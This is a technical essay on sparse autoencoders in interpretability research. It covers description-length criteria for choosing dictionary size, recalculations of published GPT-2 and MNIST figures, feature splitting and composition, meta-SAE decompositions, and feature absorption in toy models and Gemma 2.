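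The most attractive result in favour of MDL is that the procedure found strokes without being set up to look for them. But the evidence that strokes are the right parts is that they look right to people. We also know that a hand drew each digit stroke by stroke. We have no comparable account of how a language model's activation came to be, so the parts that the shortest description finds there are hard to check.

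### The GPT-2 example, recalculated

Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimate code lengths for a public SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It has 25,000 latents, 65 of which are active on average, and they allow 7 bits for each strength. The formula gives

$$65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token}.$$

Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

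At the other extreme is a dictionary with so many latents that a single active one always suffices. They suppose one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and give the cost as 13,993 bits. But the formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to the length of the label:

$$7 + 128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 2{,}006 \text{ bits}.$$

The printed figure seems to come from multiplying by 7 instead. With the correct figure, the ordinary SAE still has the shorter code, but it saves 30 percent rather than 90.

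The comparison with the dense activation needs a larger correction. The SAE loses 7 percent of the variance, while the 5,376 bits buy an almost exact copy. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair. The Gaussian formula from rate-distortion theory shows how much it matters. Allowing the dense code to lose 7 percent as well reduces its cost to at most

$$768 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473 \text{ bits}.$$

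This is the limit for an ideal code, and simple rounding would need about a quarter of a bit more per number. But the limit is lower if some directions vary more than others, as they do in real activations.

The SAE's description can also be shorter. The formula includes bits for the order of the labels, but the receiver only needs the set of active latents. There are $\binom{25{,}000}{65}$ possible sets of 65 latents, so identifying one takes about 647 bits instead of 950. With the strengths, the total is about 1,102 bits.

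| Way of sending one activation | Variance lost | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers at 7 bits each | almost none | 5,376 |
| All 768 numbers with an ideal code | 7 percent | at most 1,473 |
| One latent for every possible text | none | 2,006 |
| 65 of 25,000 latents, in order | 7 percent | 1,405 |
| 65 of 25,000 latents, as a set | 7 percent | 1,102 |

None of these figures includes the dictionary. The SAE may still be the shortest option in the table that meets the 7 percent tolerance, but its lead is modest and depends on how carefully someone encodes each alternative. Such a small lead only weakly supports the suggestion by Ayonrinde and colleagues that SAEs compress activations so well because the underlying features are sparse.

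### How much data to count

Leaving out the dictionary looks harmless because its cost is fixed, while the total length of the codes grows with every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this reason for focusing on the codes. At 8 bits per weight, the GPT-2 dictionary takes

$$25{,}000 \times 768 \times 8 \approx 154 \text{ million bits}.$$

Spread over 1 million tokens, this adds 154 bits per token, more than a tenth of the code's length. Over 300 million tokens, it adds about half a bit per token.

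MNIST is small by this standard. It has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so every thousand latents adds about 105 bits per image at the same precision. The five steps count only the codes, and counting the dictionary too would penalise wide dictionaries more heavily and could move the optimum away from the dictionary of strokes.

A less obvious problem is that the formula may have no optimum between the extremes if it leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary lengthens each label by one bit. In the GPT-2 example, each active latent then takes 22.6 bits instead of 21.6, so the doubling shortens the code only if L0 falls by more than 4.4 percent, from 65 to about 62. The threshold for the next doubling is only 4.2 percent, because one bit is a smaller share of a longer label. If every doubling lowered L0 by 5 percent, each would shorten the code by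 more than the last, and the code would keep getting shorter as the dictionary widened. The formula has a minimum between the extremes only if further doublings eventually lower L0 by too little to offset the longer labels. That would happen if the SAE had no more features to find, but it could also happen because training becomes less effective.

Including the dictionary in the description length stops this growth, but the stopping point depends on the amount of data. The table below shows the dictionary with the smallest total description length, at 8 bits per weight. It starts from the GPT-2 SAE and assumes that each doubling of the dictionary lowers L0 by 5 percent at the same error.

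| Tokens sent | Best dictionary size | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100,000 | 59 |
| 300 million | 1.6 million | 48 |
| 3 billion | 12.8 million | 41 |

The network is the same in every row. The 5 percent saving is invented, and real savings would probably shrink as the dictionary grew, but any steady benefit from widening it has the same effect.

In statistics this behaviour is sensible, since more data can justify a more detailed model. Ramírez and Sapiro even let the precision of each dictionary weight increase with the number of examples $n$, because more examples determine the weight more exactly. They use $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per weight, which is about 14 bits for 300 million activations. The behaviour is awkward only for someone who wants to know how many features a finished network has, because that number should not depend on whether the researcher counts the tokens used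 to train the SAE, the much larger number used to train the network, or all the text the network will ever process.

### Tolerance and precision

The five-step form of MDL takes the tolerance from rate-distortion theory. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) based theirs on task performance. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly suffered until 20 percent of the variance was lost. Estimating depth kept 95 percent of its accuracy only if no more than 10 percent of the variance was lost.

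The tolerance therefore depends on the task. Fel and colleagues used description length, including the dictionary and the error, mainly to compare single directions with blocks of several directions. The minima in description length were shallow and the grid of settings was coarse, so they trusted the direction of the effect rather than any particular best value.

Could a researcher avoid the tolerance by sending the error in full, as with the image patches? To some extent, yes. Suppose that the error has the same variance in every direction and follows a Gaussian distribution. Sending it to one more binary digit then adds the same number of bits for every SAE, so the precision cancels out when comparing them. What remains is a definite exchange rate. If one SAE leaves a variance of $v_1$ unexplained and another leaves $v_2$, the second saves

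$$\frac{768}{2}\log_2\frac{v_1}{v_2} \text{ bits per token}$$

on the error. Lowering the unexplained variance from 7 to 6 percent saves about 85 bits, as much as four active latents cost. The trainer should therefore keep adding latents as long as each one removes at least 3.8 percent of the remaining error.

So a full description can determine L0 without a set error tolerance, which rate-distortion theory can't do. But it requires an assumption about how the error is distributed, here that it is Gaussian. Another distribution would change the exchange rate, and therefore the best L0. The calculation also weights every direction equally, as squared error does, and the error may contain features that the SAE has missed.

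The precision of the strengths matters less, but near a flat minimum it can determine which dictionary size gives the shorter code. Using 4 bits instead of 7 reduces the GPT-2 code from 1,405 to 1,210 bits. It also makes labels a larger share of the code, so doubling the dictionary has to lower L0 by more than 5.1 percent, instead of 4.4, to shorten the code. A 5 percent drop would shorten the code with 7-bit strengths but lengthen it with 4-bit strengths. On MNIST, Ayonrinde and colleagues settled on roughly 5 bits, which changed the squared error by about 0.0001, about as much as the error varied among the SAEs they were comparing.

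### Why the latents need separate codes

An SAE would be a poor choice if we only wanted the shortest description of GPT-2's activations. The activations follow exactly from the text, so a receiver who has GPT-2 needs only the text. At GPT-2's loss of 3.139 on ordinary text, mentioned earlier, encoding the text takes about 4.5 bits per token. Sending the network's 124 million weights at 16 bits each adds 6.6 bits per token over 300 million tokens. The full description takes about 11 bits per token and reproduces every activation without error, but it explains nothing about the network, which is what we wanted to understand.

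MDL therefore needs a restriction on the allowed descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues use independent additivity, which requires that people can understand each latent on its own. They conclude that a code's description length is the sum of the lengths for the individual latents, which is why step 4 adds up separate entropies.

The choice of SAE depends on this step. An ideal joint code for all the latents has the same length under any one-to-one relabelling, because relabelling preserves the information. For example, suppose two on/off latents are independent and each is active on 10 percent of tokens. The second is then replaced with a latent that fires when exactly one of the original pair would have fired. The receiver can still recover the original pair, and a joint code takes 0.94 bits per token in both cases. Separate codes also take 0.94 bits for the original pair, but they need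 1.15 for the new pair because they can't exploit the dependence between its latents.

In general,

$$\text{sum of separate lengths} = \text{joint length} + \text{cost of ignored dependence}.$$

Among SAEs whose codes carry the same information, the procedure therefore selects the one whose latents are closest to independent. A linear decoder excludes some relabellings, including the one in this example, but allows others, such as splitting a latent into more specific ones. Selecting for independence is reasonable if the network's features are nearly independent, but many plausible features aren't. For example, legal terms tend to occur together, and every bird is an animal. In such cases, the true features might not have the shortest code when each is coded separately.

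People can also interpret latents one at a time even if the code doesn't treat them as independent. Ramírez and Sapiro let the probability that a direction is active in one image patch depend on whether it was active in three neighbouring patches, which made the code more efficient without changing the directions. A similar code for text could predict the active latents from those active on the previous token. Latents that stay active throughout a passage would then take fewer bits to encode than latents that fire on isolated words, so this code might favour a different dictionary.

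Even the method of assigning labels can determine whether a latent for a rare but real concept is worth including. Suppose an additional latent would let the GPT-2 SAE use one latent instead of two on one token in 100,000. With labels of equal length, this saves 0.0002 bits per token, but the larger dictionary makes every label slightly longer, which adds 0.004 bits per token across the 65 active latents. Adding the latent therefore increases the total description length however much data there is. If common latents have short labels and rare ones have long labels, the new latent barely affects the other labels. Each use of it then saves about 14 bits, and after about 45 million tokens the savings make up for the 6,144 bits needed to describe its direction.

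### Charging for each dictionary element

Some recent work builds the cost of the dictionary into training, instead of training many SAEs and comparing them afterwards. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|R\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_k \max_i |R_{ki}|.$$

The columns of $X$ are the examples, $D$ is the dictionary and $R_{ki}$ is the strength of element $k$ on example $i$. The last term penalizes each element once, for its greatest strength anywhere in the dataset. Using the element on more examples at no greater strength adds no penalty, so the method discourages elements that serve only a few examples. In MDL terms, the three parts of the formula represent the lengths of the error, the codes and the dictionary. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with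 Parsimonious Activation* (2025) had given a similar justification for this kind of penalty.

In a comparison on 2,000 small patches of photographs, with 128 elements available, Zhao and colleagues' method used 19 elements and had a root-mean-square error of 0.099, while a JumpReLU SAE used 61 and had an error of 0.104. Their method also estimates its own settings from the data. After a short initial run, it set $\lambda_1$ to 1.31, close to the 1.33 that an extensive search found best.

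The estimate depends on a probability model, though, which assumes that the error is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and that the strengths follow a particular family of distributions. The variance acts as a tolerance because it sets how much weight error gets relative to code length. The last term also doesn't count bits. An element with a greatest strength of 0.1 adds a tenth as much to this term as an element that reaches 1, although sending either direction takes the same number of bits.

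Zhao and colleagues also used the method to compress the image representations inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. With a dictionary of 1,024 elements, they made the representations eight times smaller while largely preserving the accuracy of the answers. The goal was more efficient processing, for which storage is a real constraint. They did not test whether the elements corresponded to concepts, so the result supports penalizing dictionary elements to save space but does not show whether the remaining elements are the model's features.

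## Feature splitting and the size of the dictionary

Description length penalizes a wider dictionary, but whether the additional latents justify the penalty depends on what they do. Some researchers compare feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one, to a picture coming into focus. Others take it as a sign that no dictionary size is correct.

The best-known case involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. The latent in the smallest dictionary fires on all base64 text. Of the three in the dictionary of 4,096, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text, stored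 in the ASCII code for English characters.

At least one of these distinctions is useful for predicting the next token. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. This is because the tokenizer normally merges two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token.

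### Refinement, new information and composition

An additional latent can refine an existing one, as the letter and digit latents do. It can also represent something the smaller dictionary missed altogether, or a combination of things the smaller dictionary already represented, such as "blue square" where there were latents for "blue" and "square".

Refinement and new information are good reasons to want a larger dictionary, at least if the network uses the added distinctions. Composition makes the code sparser but may add no information about the activation. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using L0 and squared error, so even if both improve with dictionary size, they can't conclude that the larger dictionary captures more features.

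Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would summarise these, with one latent per cluster. If so, a dictionary's size determines how finely it divides the features, and getting their number exactly right matters less than it seems. In their own comparisons, however, latents from one dictionary both split and merged to form those of the next, so the latents don't form a tree across dictionary sizes. They added that under some theories of superposition the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

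Composition would produce merging. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction. Every input is one coloured shape. An SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, or with nine, one per combination. L0, the number of latents active on each input, is 2 with six latents and 1 with nine.

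Surprisingly, description length also favours the nine. Let

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

the average number of bits needed to say whether a latent with firing probability $p$ is on or off. If all nine combinations are equally common, separate codes for the six latents take $6H(1/3) = 5.51$ bits per input, and separate codes for the nine take $9H(1/9) = 4.53$. The three additional directions cost 18,432 bits at 768 weights each and 8 bits per weight, which the shorter codes repay after about 19,000 inputs.

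The case for the six latents must rest on other grounds. If the training data contained no blue triangles, an SAE that learned combinations would have no latent for one, whereas separate latents for "blue" and "triangle" could still reconstruct it. Separate latents also fit features better when their strengths vary independently. If an activation contains two perpendicular features with strengths 1 and 0.5, a single latent pointing halfway between them leaves at least 10 percent of the squared length unexplained. Learning combinations is therefore most advantageous when features are simply on or off, or when their strengths rise and fall together.

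A real network might also represent some combinations as units. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics text. The L1 penalty might have pushed the SAE towards these combinations, or the network itself might represent them as units. If the network represented "the" and "physics" separately, its next-token scores would be the sum of support for words that follow "the" and support for words common in physics. A dedicated direction for "the" in physics text allows sharper predictions, such as noun phrases from physics. Bricken and colleagues expected this second explanation to be at least partly right.

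### When a latent for "A and B" shortens the code

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler example to find out when description length favours a combined latent. Two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, both of which fire when the features occur together. Alternatively, it can have three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The reconstructions are identical. With $p_{AB}$ for the probability that both features occur, the costs are as follows:

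$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two latents:}\quad & L_0 = p_A + p_B, \\
& \text{bits} = H(p_A) + H(p_B); \\
\text{three latents:}\quad & L_0 = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}, \\
& \text{bits} = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}).
\end{aligned}$$

L0 is lower with three latents if A and B ever occur together, but the number of bits may be higher or lower. In the table, each feature occurs on 10 percent of inputs.

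| | L0 | Bits with separate codes | Bits with an ideal joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (both on 1 percent), two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Independent, three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Both on 8 percent, two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| Both on 8 percent, three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

Adding the combined latent therefore shortens the description when the features usually occur together, but not when they are independent. With these frequencies, it breaks even when both features occur on about 2.5 percent of inputs, a correlation of only 0.16.

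For rare features the boundary takes a simple form. Each use of the combined latent replaces two codes, of $\log_2(1/p_A)$ and $\log_2(1/p_B)$ bits, with one of $\log_2(1/p_{AB})$ bits. The new latent also needs a code for all the inputs on which it is silent, which adds $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits per use. The two options cost the same when

$$p_{AB} = e\,p_A\,p_B.$$

So a combined latent shortens the codes once A and B occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. Even loosely related words and topics easily exceed this threshold. Including the length of the dictionary raises the threshold, but not by much when there is plenty of data. If A and B each occur on one token in 1,000 and together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times chance, the combined latent saves enough code length to offset the description of its direction after about 12 million tokens.

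Ayonrinde and colleagues present the boundary as a way to limit undesirable splitting, and it does reject combinations of independent features, which L0 would accept. But it doesn't test whether the network treats "A and B" as a unit. The result also depends on coding the latents separately. When the features usually occur together, a joint code for the original two latents takes 0.680 bits, slightly less than separate codes for the three latents (last column of the table).

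*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must meet at a local optimum of training, where no small change to it lowers the loss. Training keeps features separate if turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take, as with independent features. Strict hierarchies break this condition because a specific feature can't occur without the general one, and in that case the theory predicts splitting and the closely related problem of feature absorption.

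### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty and 300 million tokens each. The final column below gives description lengths calculated from their results by the method in the previous section, with 7 bits for each strength and Gaussian error with equal variance in every direction. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

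| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Change in bits per token from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −2 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | +4 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −12 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −15 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −29 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | +45 |

Each doubling reduces the error, but by less each time, from 18 percent at first to 6 percent at the end. Description length, by contrast, is lowest at 49,152 latents. That is useful for anyone who needs a rule for choosing the dictionary size, but it's weak evidence about GPT-2. All eight SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest had the least training per latent, and its L0 also rose. Longer training could therefore move the minimum.

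Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what the additional latents contribute. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the latent repeats information the smaller SAE already has. Testing every combination would take too long, so they use the cosine similarity between decoder directions as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent, and they replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE with it instead of adding it alongside them.

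Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 were novel by this test. One fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Inserting all the novel latents into the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10 percent. Chance differences between training runs can't account for most of the 657, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold.

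Adding novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones made it possible to move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Adding latents raised L0, and swapping usually lowered it. According to the paper's main text, swapping lowers the error on average, but according to an appendix, it generally raises it. Both could be true if a few swaps lower the error by a large amount. Some of the swapped latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

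These results are good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. They are weaker evidence of how many latents are refinements and how many are new, because similarity is a matter of degree. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 after looking at the data. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma.

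More recent evidence suggests that many latents persist as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had matches in every larger dictionary. The paper also tests how well the SAEs recover concepts from three hierarchies, covering word prefixes, geography and species. In some cases a general concept became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier to find again at a larger size. At every level of all three hierarchies, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries.

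So a general latent that disappears at one dictionary size may return at another. The theory predicts its return only if the trainer chooses a suitable sparsity, which makes dictionary size and L0 hard to judge separately. The 70 percent of latents that persisted may have done so because they matched features of the embedding models, or because they reflected regularities in the texts that any sparse code would exploit. The other 30 percent depended on the size of the dictionary.

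### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents of a large SAE can be decomposed further. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland, and words beginning with R.

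The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. If both the directions and the meta-dictionary were random, the best four of 2,304 entries would explain about 5 percent. A meta-dictionary trained on random directions would do somewhat better, but the gap is large enough to show that the latents share a great deal of structure. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing them with their closest counterparts made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

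Does this prove that "Einstein" is not an atomic feature? It would if the parts accounted for the whole direction. Write the latent's direction as

$$d = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + r,$$

where each $m_i$ is a scaled meta-latent direction and $r$ is what they leave unexplained. If $r$ is zero, the latent adds nothing to the activation that its parts could not add. On average, though, $r$ held 45 percent of the variance. Apart from the capital E, little in the list for Einstein distinguishes him from other famous German physicists. Whatever the network represents about him in particular could be in $r$. The matching test can't rule this out, because the four wrong candidates were random latents, and knowing that a latent concerns German science is usually enough to eliminate them.

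Similar effects on the network's output could also explain why latents share parts, without any composition. Bricken and colleagues argue that features with similar effects have similar directions. The latents for base64 letters and base64 digits support almost the same next tokens, so a meta-SAE could use one meta-latent for what they share, even if the network used each of them as a single unit. A small dictionary that summarises a large one may therefore contain broader categories, as "furniture" is to "chair", rather than more basic parts.

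An experiment on the network itself would be more informative. A researcher could add the Einstein direction to an activation, add its parts separately, and compare the effects on the output. If the whole had the same effect as its parts together, the separate latent would only serve to make the code sparser. If it produced predictions that the parts could not, as Bricken and colleagues expected of "the" in physics, there would be a reason to treat the combination as a separate feature. The decomposition of decoder directions shows that widening a dictionary doesn't ensure that its atoms are unrelated, but it doesn't settle whether the combination is a separate feature. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

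Other work treats decomposable latents as a fault to correct. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE for any latent that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared directions. This should discourage a latent for "blue square". It could also discourage a real feature that shares much of its direction with others, so the penalty relies on the assumption that atomic features have no common parts.

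### Choosing a size by computing budget

In practice, the compute available for training often determines the dictionary's size. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a procedure for dividing a fixed amount of compute between dictionary size and training steps. The compute needed grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a wider dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. After trying many combinations on a small four-layer model, the researchers could identify the size that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

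This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on the budget and on the loss, which was squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. They chose the penalty's weight by looking at which latents were most useful. Dictionaries with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in sparsity. In some cases, halving the number of latents and doubling the training changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 percent but lowered L0 by 30 percent.

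Gao and colleagues called training to the lowest error for a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because the purpose of training is to obtain the latents rather than the reconstructions. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this required grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary roughly tripled the compute. The benefit of doubling it depends on L0. According to their fitted formula, with 16 active latents, doubling removes about 9 percent of the error that a wider dictionary can remove, compared with 12 percent for 50 latents and 14 percent for 128.

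The benefit of width also depends on the layer. Zaher and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 it dips in the middle layers and peaks about five sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues had fitted their formula to GPT-4 at the same relative depth. Anyone who sets a budget from Gao's figures might therefore overestimate how much wide dictionaries help in the middle layers, where many researchers look for abstract concepts.

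Dead latents, which never fire, may be a sign that a dictionary has more latents than there are features to find, but their number also depends heavily on the training method. On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that dead latents became more common at about the dictionary size where description length began to rise, though they didn't test the link systematically. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die without countermeasures. After they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error, only 7 percent died in a dictionary of 16 million. Anthropic reported less than 1 percent with a different training method. A large share of dead latents is therefore a reason to fix the training before drawing conclusions about the network.

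A low loss also doesn't guarantee useful latents. Shi and colleagues give a toy case in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. People who inspect latents sometimes choose dictionaries with a loss well above the minimum. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) used SAEs on networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They chose dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activation, with 32 latents active on average. Smaller dictionaries gave broader latents that were harder to interpret, while larger ones gave more monosemantic latents but encouraged splitting.

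### What a falling error can mean

The steady fall in error with dictionary size has at least two explanations, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model mathematically in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose first that every feature is a single direction, either present or absent, and that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then represents the $N$ most common features, and the loss from missing the rest falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Even if a network had a definite set of features, the error would therefore keep falling until the dictionary contained nearly all of them.

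Some features may be continuous, like a circle of directions that represents the days of the week. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents or with many, each firing on a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added dozens of latents. In this case splitting never produces natural units, because any division of the circle into arcs is as good as any other equally fine division.

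If the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it, the outcome depends on which exponent is smaller. When $\alpha$ is smaller, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, latents pile up on common continuous features, and the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary finds only about 62 percent more features. The shortfall can be greater if one very common feature is continuous and all the others are simple directions. In one such simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss follows a power law in either case, so the loss curve alone doesn't show whether a larger dictionary is finding new features or subdividing old ones.

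Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real SAEs. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to $-(1+\alpha)$ in their model, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put it outside the range the model covers. Their evidence on continuous features is more helpful. When the points varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in Gemma 2 2B, whereas SAEs that densely covered a low-dimensional feature would have many. In one SAE, they checked the roughly 10 to 100 latents that had a near-duplicate, and every duplicate was dead.

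## Feature absorption when one concept implies another

A wider dictionary can also keep a general latent but make it miss some inputs it should fire on. Suppose one latent fires on words starting with S and another on the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE needs only the "short" latent if that latent's direction already includes the direction for "starts with S". The general latent then doesn't fire on "short", though it still fires on most other S words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this feature absorption.

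When a latent splits, people can still find and name the pieces. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples. Someone who inspects the examples that activate it most strongly sees only words starting with S, and has no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

The cause is hierarchy. "Short" implies "starts with S", so the specific feature (the child) never occurs without the general one (the parent).

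### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four features that have perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurs on 25 percent of inputs and each of the others on 5 percent, always with a strength of 1. The SAE has four latents, matching the number of features, and uses an L1 penalty.

When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, at the same rate as before. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features, which were still independent, stayed correct.

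A short proof shows why this lowers the training loss. Let $a$ and $b$ be the perpendicular unit directions of parent and child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Value on $a$ | Value on $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $a - \delta b$ | $a$ | $1$ | $1-\delta$ |
| Child | $b$ | $b + \delta a$ | $0$ | $1$ |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is

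$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If both features occur on a share $q$ of inputs and the parent alone on a share $r$, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

$$q\,(2-\delta) + r.$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the toy model, with $q = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

Part of this saving arises because the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, so its latent can make the same contribution to the reconstruction with a smaller value. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty on an input with both features is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Absorption still lowers this penalty, but only from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, instead of from 2 to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that absorption lowers the penalty for directions of fixed length. They extend the argument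 to TopK, where full absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to reduce error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with an average of two active latents per input. Representing the true features would have taken 2.14 active latents on average, which was over the limit, whereas the absorbed code took only 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the limit is high enough for the true features. In a language model, though, some reconstruction error nearly always remains, and a latent freed by absorption can be used to reduce it.

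Absorption can also be partial. A latent with a fixed direction can reproduce only one ratio between the parent's strength and the child's. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent direction and the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. It fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. When this was true of 5 percent of the child's occurrences, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

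### "Short" in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a real network, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the same activations.

In one layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, is active instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

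The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while removing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. After they subtracted the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is better evidence than the cosine similarity alone, because it shows that the model's answer depended on the S component absorbed into the "short" latent.

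To measure how common this is, they first find the latent, or the small group of latents, that best detects each letter. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. Such a word counts as a case of absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction resembles the probe's. The absorption rate is

$$\frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words with this letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

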